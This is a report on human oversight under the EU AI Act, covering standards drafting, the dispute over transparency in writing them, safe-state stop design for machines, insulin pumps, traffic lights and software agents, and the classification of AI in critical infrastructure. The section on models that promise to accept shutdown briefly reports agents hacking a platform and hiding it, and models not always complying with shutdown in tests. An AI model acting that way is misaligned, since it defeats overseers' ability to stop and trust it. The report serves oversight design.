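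prEN 18228 describes the risk process on which the oversight draft seems to depend. Providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the process covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The ambulance company would probably use it to find the problem with old phone locations, then use prEN 18229-3 to decide what the dispatcher needs to be able to do about it. If the company followed only the oversight standard, it would still have to show in some other way that its risk management met Article 9.

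Even after a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard does not fully satisfy the Act's requirements. The Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. If clause 5.2.4 turned out to excuse too much, for example, the Commission could presumably exclude that clause and keep the presumption of conformity for the rest of the standard.

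### The dispute over who writes the standards

When human intervention is "infeasible" is partly a value judgement. A robot manufacturer and a nurses' union could agree on how quickly a person can react and still disagree about whether a hospital should use a machine that acts faster. The European Ombudsman similarly wrote of the AI standards in general that CEN and CENELEC would face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

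Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that these choices were being made in private. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the committee.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and it did not hold records of the experts' affiliations. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identities or employers without their consent. However, StandICT.eu, which runs a fellowship for standards experts, publicly names three fellows involved in the human oversight draft, two of them as convenors.

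On whether industry dominates the committee, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an independent consultant may have industry clients and the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations. The complainant had wanted consultants to disclose such clients. The Commission also defended a central role for industry, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That is a reasonable argument for including many company engineers, but it hardly justifies keeping their employers secret.

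Cost also limits who takes part. A speaker presenting the trade unions' experience at a CEN and CENELEC event (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate. National standards bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have 34 experts, one to send to each. Its right to give a formal opinion has "limited teeth". However, ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness and receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields.

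The two sides also disagree about what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in a 2024 case about access to standards, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas and minutes because they produce no legal effects. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to documents from the drafting process. If the Commission is right, people should be able to get the oversight standard from it once the standard is cited, but not the minutes that would explain how clause 5.2.4 came to be included.

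Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encourages the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and adds a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December.

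The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 law on European standardisation with a regulation that adds requirements on transparency and inclusivity, according to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and the first version of the oversight standard may well be finished before they do.

### What if no standard is ready by December 2027?

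The deadline would still stand. Providers would have to justify their stop functions without a presumption of conformity, unless the Commission filled the gap with common specifications. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may adopt these if the standards bodies miss the deadline in its request and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The committee has already missed its deadlines, but the second condition is less clearly met while a draft on oversight is this far along. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption as one that follows a harmonised standard. But a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so in practice common specifications put more pressure on providers than a voluntary standard does.

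In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered a standard that did not satisfy the requirements. In the meantime, it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. Guidance would be quicker to produce and could answer practical questions, such as whether a provider may offer an override in place of a stop, but following it would not give a presumption of conformity.

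The absence of a standard would affect some providers more than others. A company selling recruitment software assesses its own product either way, so it would mainly have to explain in more detail how the product complies. Under Article 43, a provider of biometric identification may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without either, it must use an outside body, and may have to wait if its competitors need one too.

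Until harmonised standards are available, providers can use national guidance, such as the practical recommendations on human oversight from AESIA, the Spanish authority. It would be awkward for AESIA to penalise a provider for following those recommendations, but a German or Polish authority would be free to disagree with them.

Even as a draft, prEN 18229-3 is probably the most useful document for many providers. Because CEN and CENELEC plan to leave most comments for the next version, the first published version may not differ much from the enquiry draft. The ambulance company could buy the draft now, work through its clauses, and record how long a dispatcher has to react, which failures leave no time for a person to act, and what happens to waiting callers after the stop. If the standard arrived late or the Commission refused to cite it, the company would have no presumption of conformity,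 but it would already have written most of the explanation an authority could ask for.

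## What is a safe state when a system cannot simply be switched off?

A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. Traffic lights or an insulin pump may not be, but Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state. The draft oversight standard seems to cover this only briefly, so most of the detail has to come from machine safety, where the stop button originated. When stopping the whole process would be unsafe, it is usually best to stop only the AI and keep the process running under a simpler system. That system has to be working before anyone presses the button.

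### How a machine stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes the categories in the European version. A category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that produce movement. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards.

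A heavy grinding wheel with no separate brake might go on turning for a minute after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows the wheel to a standstill within a few seconds and only then loses power. Cutting the power at once therefore leaves the hazard in place for longer here, even though it sounds like the most cautious choice.

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for an emergency, but category 2 is not and is reserved for changes of operating mode. This is presumably because category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a faulty controller could start the machine moving again, and that fault may be why somebody pressed the button. If the controller is an AI system that has just behaved inexplicably, this is a strong argument for disconnecting it from the motors rather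 than only instructing it to keep the machine still.

*Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, applies the same scheme to robot arms. In a category 2 stop, the arm keeps to its planned path while it slows down, which matters if something fragile is beside that path. A surgical arm is harder to stop safely. Springs can close an arm's brakes when the power fails, so cutting the power doesn't necessarily make the arm go slack. But the brakes then lock the arm wherever it is, and if it is clamped on tissue, the surgeon also needs a way to release it by hand. None of the three categories provides that, so the provider has to add it.

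An operator can stop a machine without switching everything off. Leuze's *E-Stop*, another manufacturer's page, distinguishes an emergency stop, which halts dangerous movement, from an emergency off, which shuts down a flow of energy. After an emergency stop, the electronics that control a motor can still have voltage, as long as the motor can't move. The same separation is possible with AI systems. If a system steers machinery, its overseer needs to stop the system's commands from reaching the machinery but can leave the server on, which also preserves the logs that investigators will want.

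### What an emergency stop is for

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets the rules for the emergency stop. A single human action must be able to trigger the stop at any time and in any operating mode. The stop overrides the machine's other functions, but must not impair protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

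The machine also has to stop without creating new hazards and without any further human action. That can require a particular rate of deceleration or a fixed shutdown sequence, and some equipment may have to keep running throughout. ISO gives the example of magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece. An emergency stop that cut the current to an electrically powered chuck while the workpiece was spinning would throw the workpiece across the workshop.

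The most important rule for AI is probably that nobody should have to consider the effects of a stop before pressing the button. The designer considers them in advance, so that a machinist who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller can press it immediately. Article 14 doesn't state this rule, but the phrase "a halt in a safe state" comes close. If a control room engineer has a few seconds to work out whether the stop will flood a street, the provider has left part of its design work to her.

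ISO treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them. This fits the design-first approach of the AI Act's risk management rules. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Article 14 has no such exemption, although a provider could still argue proportionality in a clear case.

Following ISO 13850 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14, and AI built into machinery comes under separate rules. Article 14 also applies outside emergencies. An overseer may want to pause a system for two minutes while she checks a camera, and something like a category 2 stop would suit that purpose. A provider that offers both a pause and an emergency stop should make them hard to confuse, because an overseer who presses pause in an emergency leaves the system connected.

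### Processes that have to keep running

An engineer can check whether a process is safe when halted by working out what would happen over the next minute, hour and day if all commands to it stopped. A conveyor belt stays where it is. A vaccine refrigerator is fine after a minute and probably after an hour, but by the next day the vaccines may be useless. A state can therefore be safe for only a limited time, and a provider that calls a state safe should specify for how long.

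Suppose a hospital patient with type 1 diabetes wears an insulin pump, and an AI system adjusts the dose every five minutes using a glucose sensor. The sensor malfunctions and gives a high reading when the patient's glucose is normal. The AI triples the dose. A nurse notices and presses stop.

Stopping the insulin would be safe for a while, and some pumps do it automatically when glucose is falling. But a patient who gets no insulin for several hours can develop a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The stop function therefore needs to stop the AI without stopping the pump for long, and there are roughly three ways to do this.

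The pump can fall back to a simpler controller, such as a background dose that a doctor programmed in advance. The dose does not depend on the sensor, so a sensor fault cannot affect it. A fallback that read the same sensor would repeat the AI's mistake. But if the doctor set the dose two years ago and the patient has since gained 15 kilograms, it may be wrong, and nobody will have noticed because the AI has been correcting for it every five minutes.

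Alternatively, the pump can hold a setting. Holding the most recent one would continue the tripled dose. People often press stop because the latest command was wrong, so a design that freezes that command preserves the error. The pump would instead need to store the last setting that had passed an independent check, such as a limit set by the doctor. Even a good setting becomes outdated, since a rate that suited the patient after breakfast could be dangerous at midnight.

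The last option is to hand control to a person. The nurse can set the dose herself, but she may be out of practice if the AI has done it for months. She also needs to know the true glucose level and how much of the insulin already given is still acting. If the screen shows only the faulty reading, she is in no better position than the AI was. If an automatic alarm had triggered the stop while she was with another patient, nobody would have controlled the pump until she arrived.

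A system that hands over to a person therefore also needs one of the other two fallbacks to operate until that person acts. A sensible design for the pump would briefly suspend insulin if the patient had already received too much, then give the programmed dose, sound an alarm, and continue that dose until the nurse changed it.

### Stopping an AI system that sets traffic lights

Suppose an AI system uses cameras to monitor traffic and set the length of each green light at a crossroads where a busy main road meets a side street with a school on it. (Whether such a system is high-risk is a separate legal question that doesn't affect the engineering.) At 8.20 on a Monday morning, an overseer in the city's control room sees that the AI has kept the side street and the pedestrian crossing on red for six minutes. Children are starting to run across between cars, so she presses stop.

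The crudest design cuts the power to the signals. This is a category 0 stop, and it ends the AI's control, but dark signals are not a safe state outside a school at 8.20. In many European countries, drivers must then follow the priority signs or, where there are none, give way to traffic from the right. Some will instead drive through at 50 kilometres an hour because they haven't noticed the dark signals, and a blind pedestrian loses the sound that indicates when to cross.

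Switched-off traffic lights might be safe at three in the morning on a quiet street with clear give-way signs. Flashing amber would be better because it warns drivers, and many European cities already use it at night. But it needs power and a working controller, so the system cannot be switched off completely.

If the signals instead freeze, like a machine after a category 2 stop, the main road stays green and the side street stays red. No two streams of traffic have a green light at the same time, so for the first few seconds the junction is as safe as it was before. But the overseer pressed stop because the side street had been red for too long, and now it will stay red until an engineer arrives. More children will run across. Drivers in the side street will conclude that the light is broken and edge out into traffic that still has a green light.

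Freezing every light on red would avoid favouring one road, but people won't wait at a red light indefinitely, and an ambulance may be in the queue. A frozen signal is acceptable for a few seconds while something else takes over, but after several minutes it is dangerous, whatever colour it shows.

The third design switches to a fixed-time programme. A controller in a roadside cabinet repeats a 90-second cycle, with 45 seconds of green for the main road, 20 for the side street, 15 for pedestrians and 10 for the changes between them. The cycle doesn't adjust to the number of waiting cars, so the queue on the main road will probably be longer than when the AI is working well. But everybody gets a turn and can see when it is, so this state is safe for Monday morning traffic and could remain safe for weeks.

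How the junction reaches its safe state also matters. If the controller jumped into the middle of its cycle, the main road could go from green to red with no amber, and cars would brake hard or run the light. The controller should end the current green normally, show amber, keep every direction on red for a couple of seconds to clear the junction, and then start the cycle. The lights will therefore seem not to respond for a short time after the overseer presses the button. The control room screen should show her that the change is under way, or she may start pressing other buttons.

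### What the fallback needs

The fixed-time programme is a reliable fallback only if it is maintained and runs on separate hardware from the AI. If both run on the same computer, a crash stops both and the junction goes dark. The roadside cabinet is a natural place for the separate hardware. Modern signal controllers can also contain a circuit that prevents green lights in conflicting directions, whatever command arrives. That circuit should stay outside the AI's control, so that even a badly faulty AI can cause poor timing but not a collision between vehicles that both have a green light.

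The controller in the cabinet should follow the AI only while it receives a signal from the AI every second. If the signal stops, the controller starts the fixed-time programme, so the stop button only has to block the signal. A cut cable or a crashed server has the same effect as the button, whereas a "stop" message might never arrive. A drawback is that a brief network fault can trigger the fallback unnecessarily, and the city may be tempted to lengthen the delay before the fallback starts until it is too long to be useful.

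The cabinet also needs its own backup power, because otherwise the signals go dark in every power cut. A battery can keep the programme running for a few hours, depending on the battery and the lamps.

The fallback's settings may also be out of date. The city may have written the 90-second cycle before the school opened, and a cycle with no pedestrian stage would be a poor fallback for this junction. The clock also needs to be accurate if the timings differ between rush hour and night, or if neighbouring junctions coordinate their greens. People tend to neglect the settings and the clock while the AI works well, because nobody drives through the old programme and complains about it.

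Regular tests are needed because a city has little reason to rely on a fallback that nobody has tried since installation. The city could run the junction on the fixed-time programme for one morning every three months, in real traffic with an engineer watching, which would also give the overseers some practice. On another day, it could disconnect the battery charger to see how long the lights last. Traffic will be slightly worse on the test mornings, and a city that bought an AI system to shorten queues may not want to explain why it turned the system off.

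The provider has to design how the system switches to its fallback. It should also list the maintenance the fallback needs, and how often, in the instructions for use, which the city must follow. If the instructions don't mention the battery, the city probably won't learn that it needs maintenance until it fails during a power cut.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. As in the machinery rule on resets, the AI should not resume control automatically when the network recovers or somebody releases the button. A person should first find out why the AI held the side street on red, and then deliberately return control of the junction to it.

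### Systems with no moving parts

Halting software that only makes decisions doesn't cause anything to fall or collide, but it leaves past decisions in force, like the rejection emails that the recruiter could not recall by pressing the button. If a bank switches off a faulty credit-scoring system at noon, the 140 people whom it wrongly refused that morning still have no loan, and some may already have lost a flat to another buyer. The stop also affects people who apply at one o'clock, because if the bank makes no decisions, the delay harms them too.

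A safe state for the bank's system probably means that it issues no new scores and that staff or an older scoring method handle urgent applications. Stopping the system does not reverse the wrong refusals already made. Reversing them is the larger part of the problem, and the bank can do it only if the provider's records show which version of the system scored each applicant.

Software agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other programs, raise a further difficulty because they can be stopped halfway through a task. Suppose the agent that processes benefit claims has to update 600 housing payments after a rise in rents. For each tenant, it cancels the old payment, sets up a new one and queues a letter. At the 214th tenant, the overseer notices that the agent has been leaving out children when it calculates the amounts. She presses stop after the agent has cancelled that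 tenant's old payment but before it has set up the new one, so the tenant's housing payment will not arrive.

Setting up the new payment before cancelling the old one would have reduced the harm. An interruption would then have left the tenant with two payments instead of none, and the authority could have sorted that out later. Better still, the payment system could treat the two steps as a unit, so that either both take effect or neither does. Database programmers have worked this way for decades, but it gets difficult when the steps involve different organisations, such as a council and a bank.

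To stop the agent, the authority first revokes its credentials, the passwords or digital keys it uses to get into other systems. This is the closest equivalent to cutting the power to a motor, but it may not take effect immediately. Some keys remain valid until they expire, often after an hour, unless the receiving system checks whether the issuer has withdrawn them. If the agent has passed part of the work to other agents with their own keys, the authority must revoke those too.

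Revoking the agent's key does not stop actions the agent has already handed over. The bank may hold 213 new payment orders for Friday, and a printing firm may hold 213 letters. Both will go out on schedule because neither firm needs the key any more. Somebody has to cancel them separately, and will need a list of everything queued and a contact at the bank who can act before Friday.

Some actions will already be complete when the agent is stopped. The authority can restore a cancelled payment and recover an overpayment, though recovery may take months. It can't undo a tenant's having read a letter, or bring back a tenant who moved out because of it. A provider can deal with such irreversible actions only beforehand, by requiring a person's approval or building in a delay. If letters aren't printed until the next morning, the overseer can still do some good by stopping the agent overnight.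 The agent shouldn't reverse its own actions, since its misunderstanding of the rules caused the errors.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a proposal that refers directly to Article 14, describes a controller outside the agent that can block its actions until a designated person decides what should happen. The person can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent, end the session or postpone the decision. The agent cannot opt out, and the application running it cannot suppress the block. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one author's work in progress and expires in March 2027 unless he updates it.

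Sato writes that the block implements the "stop" capability in Article 14, which slightly overstates what it does. Enforcement from outside the agent is a good basis for that capability. However, the ten standard triggers for a block, such as a breach of policy, a spent budget or the agent's own uncertainty, don't include an overseer deciding to stop the agent after seeing something wrong, though suspending the agent's whole mission appears to have that effect. The draft also allows a configuration in which the agent resumes normal operation if nobody answers in time. That might be reasonable for a routine query about a hotel booking, but a provider relying on the mechanism for Article 14 should rule it out, because the agent could resume after a stop while the overseer is away.

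A block also does not make the half-finished task safe. If the controller freezes the benefits agent after it has cancelled one payment but before it has set up the next, the tenant is no better off than before. The provider still has to decide when the agent can stop without leaving anyone stranded.

### Models that promise to accept shutdown

Developers have begun to promise that the models themselves will cooperate. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that people can understand, and it would count any breach as a failure. An agent that finished all 600 benefit claims by ignoring a stop command would therefore have failed, even if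 its calculations were accurate.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s New AI Rules Say Models Must Never Resist Human Shutdown* (2026) reports that Microsoft is not training its current models on the code and plans to start using it in 2027, after a six-week public consultation. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and had sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight.

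These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but training does not always produce that behaviour. In tests, some models have not always complied with shutdown.

Even a low rate of refusal matters, because a model may be more likely to refuse when something else has gone wrong. An overseer presses stop when she suspects that the model has misunderstood its task or that somebody has tampered with its instructions. If the stop works only when the model obeys, it depends on the component she no longer trusts. This strengthens the case for the kind of constraint described in Recital 73, such as a lock on the payment system. A lock is also easier to test, because a model that obeyed every command in a test might still disobey in an unfamiliar situation.

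A model that accepts shutdown is still useful because it can finish setting up the tenant's payment, leave the next claim alone and write a note on what remains to be done, none of which a lock can do. The provider can combine the model's cooperation with a lock, as in a category 1 stop. When the overseer presses the button, a separate program immediately blocks all new claims and gives the agent, say, 20 seconds to complete the one it has started. After 20 seconds, the program revokes the agent's credentials, whether or not the agent has finished.

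The grace period carries some risk, because a hijacked agent could do damage in 20 seconds. The provider could add a second button that cuts access at once, but then the overseer would have to decide which kind of emergency she was facing, and the machinery standard is meant to spare her that sort of decision. The provider should probably keep one button and allow the agent to do nothing during the 20 seconds except finish the payment it has already begun.

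## Does the requirement cover AI that runs power, water, gas, heating and road networks?

The requirement covers some of this AI. Point 2 of Annex III lists AI systems intended for use as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission's draft guidelines limit this to AI that protects a network and is used by an operator that a member state has designated as critical. An AI system that only runs the network could therefore be excluded, and Article 14 would then not require its provider to supply a stop function. But the Omnibus, which entered into force about two months after the draft appeared, makes such an exclusion harder to justify.

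The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and later extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have done so as of early December, so the draft's tests and examples may still change. The final guidelines won't be binding either, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

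### What counts as protecting a network

Paragraphs 178 to 206 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component, and a critical entity must use it in one of the listed sectors.

Whether a system is a safety component depends mainly on what the AI itself protects. Under paragraph 180, the assessment must focus on whether the AI "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure" against risks that would lead to physical harm to people or damage to property. Paragraph 184 narrows this to six safety functions, and a safety component must perform at least one of them:

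- (a) detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in the network;
- (b) detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglecting it could directly endanger the infrastructure and people;
- (c) preventing harm, for example by blocking the start of an operation when something is abnormal;
- (d) controlling or limiting harm, for example by adjusting how part of the infrastructure works;
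- (e) mitigating the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop in a dangerous condition;
- (f) controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

In a water network, an AI system that raises an alarm when pressure in the mains climbs towards bursting point performs function (a). If it also stops the pumps, it probably performs (e) as well. A system that only works out when electricity for pumping is cheapest performs none of the six functions.

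"Physical integrity" is a poor test for some dangers. Bacteria in drinking water can make people ill without damaging the pipes. Recital 55 of the Act treats protecting people as an alternative to protecting the infrastructure, but the Commission's draft guidelines largely merge the two. Read literally, the draft could exclude an AI system that detects contamination. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, because one of its examples of a high-risk water system predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. The final guidelines could remove the doubt by following the recital more closely.

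### What the draft leaves out

Paragraph 181 excludes AI that is merely supportive, informational, organisational or aimed at optimisation. It therefore excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand, recommends actions to grid staff or checks photographs of newly installed meters. It also excludes a platform that analyses traffic to improve its flow, if the platform does not itself trigger changes that affect safety.

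AI used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component either. The European Commission gives the example of a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts hackers so that defenders can study or block them. This exclusion follows Recital 55, although a cyberattack can cause physical damage, for example if a hacker opens a valve and floods a street. The exclusion does not cover a system that also has a direct safety role, such as one that looks for network intruders and shuts down an overheating turbine.

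The draft treats nuclear power separately because other EU law regulates it. An AI system that monitors reactor cooling falls outside point 2, while one that protects the equipment carrying the plant's electricity to the grid could fall inside, even though a cooling failure could do more harm. The draft also leaves oil out of the gas category and hydrogen out of the electricity category.

An excluded system could still be high-risk through the product route, for example as part of a cable car.

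### When an independent backup counts

Suppose the hilly town's mains also have mechanical relief valves, which open at 10 bar without electricity or software. If the AI misses a pressure surge, the valves let water out and the mains stay intact. Under paragraph 186, anyone classifying the AI should take into account a redundant or backup system that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm.

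The paragraph doesn't specify whether a backup counts for or against calling the AI a safety component, or how much weight it deserves, but the examples make the direction fairly clear. The European Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because the existing safety systems would keep working independently of it. The relief valves therefore weaken the case for calling the AI a safety component, but they don't settle it, because the draft lists AI pressure sensors in water networks as high-risk regardless of whether the network has valves.

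A backup should count only if it would work when the AI fails, so a valve that has rusted shut wouldn't count. The backup also has to prevent the harm that the AI's failure could cause. A relief valve protects against too much water pressure, but it doesn't help if the AI lets the pressure fall too low, when dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks in the mains.

Paragraph 186 fits awkwardly with Article 14. A safe stop often depends on a simpler system that can take over from the AI. If the network already has one, the provider can argue that its AI is not a safety component. If that is right, Article 14 doesn't require a stop function, and the Act doesn't require anybody to maintain the backup. The water company might later remove the backup valves to save money, and the classification would then rest on a backup that no longer existed. A careful provider would make keeping the valves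 a written condition of use.

The incentive can also do some good. If a water company installs good relief valves because of paragraph 186, the town is probably safer than it would be with a stop button and no valves.

### Which operators count

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services from disruptions such as floods and sabotage, gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. These are operators whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service they provide.

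Article 3(62) of the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from that directive. The European Commission concludes from this, in paragraph 190, that an AI system is high-risk under point 2 only if a designated critical entity uses it. But the directive's definition is wider, covering any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service, and does not mention designation. The Commission's reading has the advantage of a definite list of operators, but a court could reject it.

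Some sectors are also defined more broadly than others. Electricity includes generation, transmission, distribution, storage and some market services. Heating includes only district heating and cooling, so a boiler in a block of flats is not covered. Water includes both drinking water and waste water. Road traffic includes traffic control and intelligent transport systems, unless these are a non-essential part of a public body's general activity.

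That last exception matters for the school crossroads, where an AI system kept the side street on red for six minutes. The draft lists adaptive traffic lights as an example of high-risk AI. But a city council that runs traffic lights alongside schools, parks and refuse collection might never become a critical entity, and its system would then fall outside point 2, even though the danger to the children would be the same.

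Providers may not know which of their customers are critical entities, and the draft does not require operators to reveal their status. A provider may choose to meet the high-risk requirements for every customer, or a critical entity may demand compliance in its tender documents without explaining why.

This should work for a national grid company with a large procurement department, but less well for a small firm selling one pressure monitor to 300 waterworks. The firm has to classify its product by intended use before the first sale, and the classification depends on whether its customers are critical entities, which they may keep secret. The draft also has no rule for a waterworks that buys the monitor in 2028 and becomes a critical entity in 2030.

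### Four systems compared

The following classifications assume that a critical entity uses the system.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | The draft lists it because it controls or limits physical harm on the road. A separate circuit that prevents conflicting green lights weakens the case but probably does not defeat it. |
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes | The draft lists it as a safety component. Independent relief valves could support an argument for excluding a particular system. |
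| AI that forecasts electricity demand | No | It helps to optimise the grid, while other systems handle the core safety functions. |
| AI that directly sets grid voltage or power flows | Disputed, but probably yes if its failure would endanger people | The draft has no matching example. The amended Act supports inclusion, while Recital 55 and the draft's focus on protection point the other way. |

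National authorities supervise the provider of a system under point 2 even if the provider also built the general-purpose model inside it, because the European Parliament and Council excluded critical infrastructure from the AI Office's exclusive powers. The system's operator doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### The disputed case of a grid controller

In most of Europe, the voltage at a household socket should stay within about 10% of 230 volts. Rooftop solar panels push it up on sunny afternoons, and heat pumps and car chargers pull it down in the evening. Suppose a regional grid company lets an AI system adjust its transformers every few minutes and redirect power when a line nears its limit, without a person approving each adjustment.

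The argument that this controller is high-risk starts with the second half of the definition in Article 3(14), which covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The controller's provider might describe its purpose as reducing energy losses, but a fault that sends 280 volts into homes could make appliances overheat and start fires.

The Omnibus strengthens this argument. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar purposes. But under Article 6(1b), systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still "shall qualify as safety components". DLA Piper explains that this includes optimisation systems whose failure would have that effect. The change also reaches beyond the product route, since White & Case notes that the clarified term matters for point 2 of Annex III.

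The draft provides some support, since function (d) includes controlling a specific behaviour of the infrastructure and adjusting it, which describes the grid controller quite well. Traffic lights are also a close comparison, because in both cases an AI system keeps a flow within safe limits and a bad command can cause unintended physical harm.

The opposing argument relies on Recital 55, which describes safety components in critical infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A smoke alarm fits that description because a data centre can run without one. A voltage controller may not, since the grid needs something to control its voltage. On this view, point 2 covers safety equipment added to a network but doesn't cover the controller, which is part of the network's ordinary machinery.

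The provider could add that the controller's purpose is to deliver electricity efficiently. According to recital 7 of the Omnibus, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider determines. The provider could also point to the grid's protective relays, which automatically disconnect a line when the current gets too high. Under paragraph 186, these relays might count as an independent backup.

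The relays protect equipment, but they can still put people at risk. A relay protects a line by disconnecting it, which may leave 20,000 homes without electricity in January. The Commission tends to treat loss of service as different from direct physical harm. For a short outage it usually is, but losing power can physically harm somebody who depends on a ventilator.

The controller is therefore probably high-risk if its failure would endanger people despite the independent protection. Recital 55 weighs against this reading, but a recital cannot override an article, and Article 6(1b) is clearer and more recent. The phrase "would endanger" still leaves room to consider backups. It also omits property, so a provider whose optimisation system could at worst ruin a transformer has a better chance of staying outside the high-risk category.

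### Where the draft's examples conflict

The draft's section on safety components in infrastructure has little on systems that are dangerous only when they fail. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains the whole category by what a failure or malfunction could do to people's lives and health. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also concludes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough for a system to qualify, whatever purpose the provider states.

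The same reasoning appears in some of the examples. The European Commission classes an intelligent traffic control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and obstruct ambulances. But it excludes an AI system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, even though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. Its stated reason is that the system has no direct link to potential harm, but the link between a traffic control system and harm caused by a delayed ambulance is not very direct either.

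Function (b) covers AI that detects worn parts whose neglect could directly endanger people, but the draft's examples exclude predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. The two could be reconciled by considering whether the AI replaces inspections. An AI system that predicts cracks in a bridge is an extra precaution if inspectors check the bridge every year anyway, but it may be a safety component if the operator has stopped those inspections and relies on the AI instead. The draft would be more useful if it made this distinction explicit, because two companies selling nearly identical software could currently each cite a passage that supports the classification they prefer.

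The draft's examples of anomaly detection on the electricity grid are harder to reconcile. The draft includes AI that looks for unusual patterns in grid data and supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. It excludes AI that looks for unusual patterns for a human operator to check, because this only enriches the operator's decisions. It also excludes a system that warns the control room of an impending outage. The included system may be closer to an urgent decision, but all three would presumably help an operator decide whether to disconnect a line.

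The presence of a human operator should not decide whether a system is high-risk, since under paragraph 70 a provider can't take a system out of that class just by adding a human reviewer. Yet the explanation for excluding several of the grid systems relies on a person making the final decision. Their providers could instead try to use the Article 6(3) exemption, perhaps by arguing that the AI performs only a preparatory task. They would then have to register the system, which would let an authority find it, whereas a provider that concludes its AI is not a safety component has no duty to register it.

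The draft is also inconsistent about AI systems that infrastructure can run without. It includes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges, noting that the bridge's managers don't need it and that it is "comparable to an emergency button". But it excludes traffic analytics and road maintenance tools partly because the network can function without them. Recital 55 supports the reasoning about the bridge, so a system should not be excluded only because the network could run without it.

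Two other examples that the draft classes as high-risk seem out of place. One is a translation tool for transport staff, which looks more like the supportive AI that paragraph 181 excludes. The other is AI surveillance of the perimeter of an electricity site. Paragraph 185 excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and perimeter surveillance is usually meant to keep third parties out.

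### Is a narrow category proportionate?

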